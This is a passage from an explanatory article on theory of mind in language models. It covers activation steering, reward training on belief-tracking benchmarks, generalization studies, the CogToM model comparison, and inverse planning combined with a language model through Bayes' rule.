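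The researchers then altered the activity, as Anthropic's researchers later did with emotions. They pushed it in the direction that marks a statement as true for Noor and false in reality. On questions about belief, this raised the false-belief score from 33% to 66% (last row of the table). A push in a random direction left the score at 33%, so these patterns do affect the answers.

Part of the push's effect may have been to make the model more likely to answer that people are mistaken, whether or not they are. Its scores fell in every version where the character had seen the change. Averaged over both versions, accuracy rose from 64% to 75.5% on questions about belief but fell from 56.5% to 52.5% on questions that required working backwards from an action. If the model had become better at telling the two situations apart, both averages should have risen.

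### Training on the tests

Another way to improve a language model is to reward correct answers. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models this way on 3,200 questions about who thinks what. Each answer scored 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, with a further point for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training questions went only up to third order, but the smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 46.2%.

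The models' written reasoning did not always improve with their accuracy. One small model's accuracy on a related test nearly doubled while its responses became 88% shorter, and the smallest models often just repeated the answer. Larger models, with 7 billion weights, wrote reasoning that kept track of who had seen what, and another model also answered better when given that reasoning. Lu and colleagues then trained the same models to reproduce correct answers without any reasoning. This worked about as well, and it raised the smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions to 88.2%. They suggest that the benchmarks may not require simulating minds step by step.

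That conclusion is right about written reasoning, but a network could track beliefs without writing anything down. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small language models from scratch on only first-order questions about Sally-Anne stories. With three containers to choose from, the models then correctly answered 56–79% of second-order questions, such as what Oliver thinks Jack believes. Chance would be 33%, but a network that ignored Oliver and gave Jack's belief would also beat chance, because the two answers are often the same.

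Lu and colleagues also found gains on stories from other benchmarks, whereas *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* came to the opposite conclusion. They may disagree because of how much the new stories differed from the training stories. Stories in which objects move between containers while people come and go follow a few rules, which a model can learn without learning much about people.

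### How do newer models compare?

The broadest recent comparison in Cuzzolin's survey is CogToM (2026), which tested 22 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 types about emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal speech. The models' abilities were uneven, with persistent weaknesses in particular areas. Stronger models had come out by December 2026, so those weaknesses may have shrunk. Results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

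The survey also helps explain why nobody can yet rank language models against the designs with built-in beliefs. Most benchmarks for language models test no other kind of system, and Cuzzolin reviewed only about five that do. A system like BIPaCK can't read a story about Noor unless somebody first translates the story into objects, goals and costs.

### Letting a language model do the translating

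Combining the two kinds of system removes some of that work. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* uses a language model to propose what a person might believe or want and to estimate how likely each action would be in each case. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's likely beliefs and desires from their actions. On a task modelled on the food trucks, the combination came close to the best possible answers and did better than language models on their own.

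This division of labour suits GPT-4's scores, which were high for predicting actions from beliefs and low for inferring beliefs from actions, because the language model only has to do the first. As an invented example, suppose Noor pours from the pitcher without checking it. The language model estimates a 95% probability that she would do this if she believed it held oat milk, and 10% if she knew about the almond milk. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she believes it holds oat milk is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

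The MMToM-QA benchmark comes with a similar system. The benchmark has 134 videos of people doing things at home and 600 questions that may require both the video and a written description to answer. It provides one of the few comparisons of inverse planning and language models on the same questions.

The combination still depends on the language model's estimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a barista who knew about the almond milk would pour it anyway, that error will affect the conclusion reached with Bayes' rule. The combination also can't find the right explanation unless the language model proposes it.
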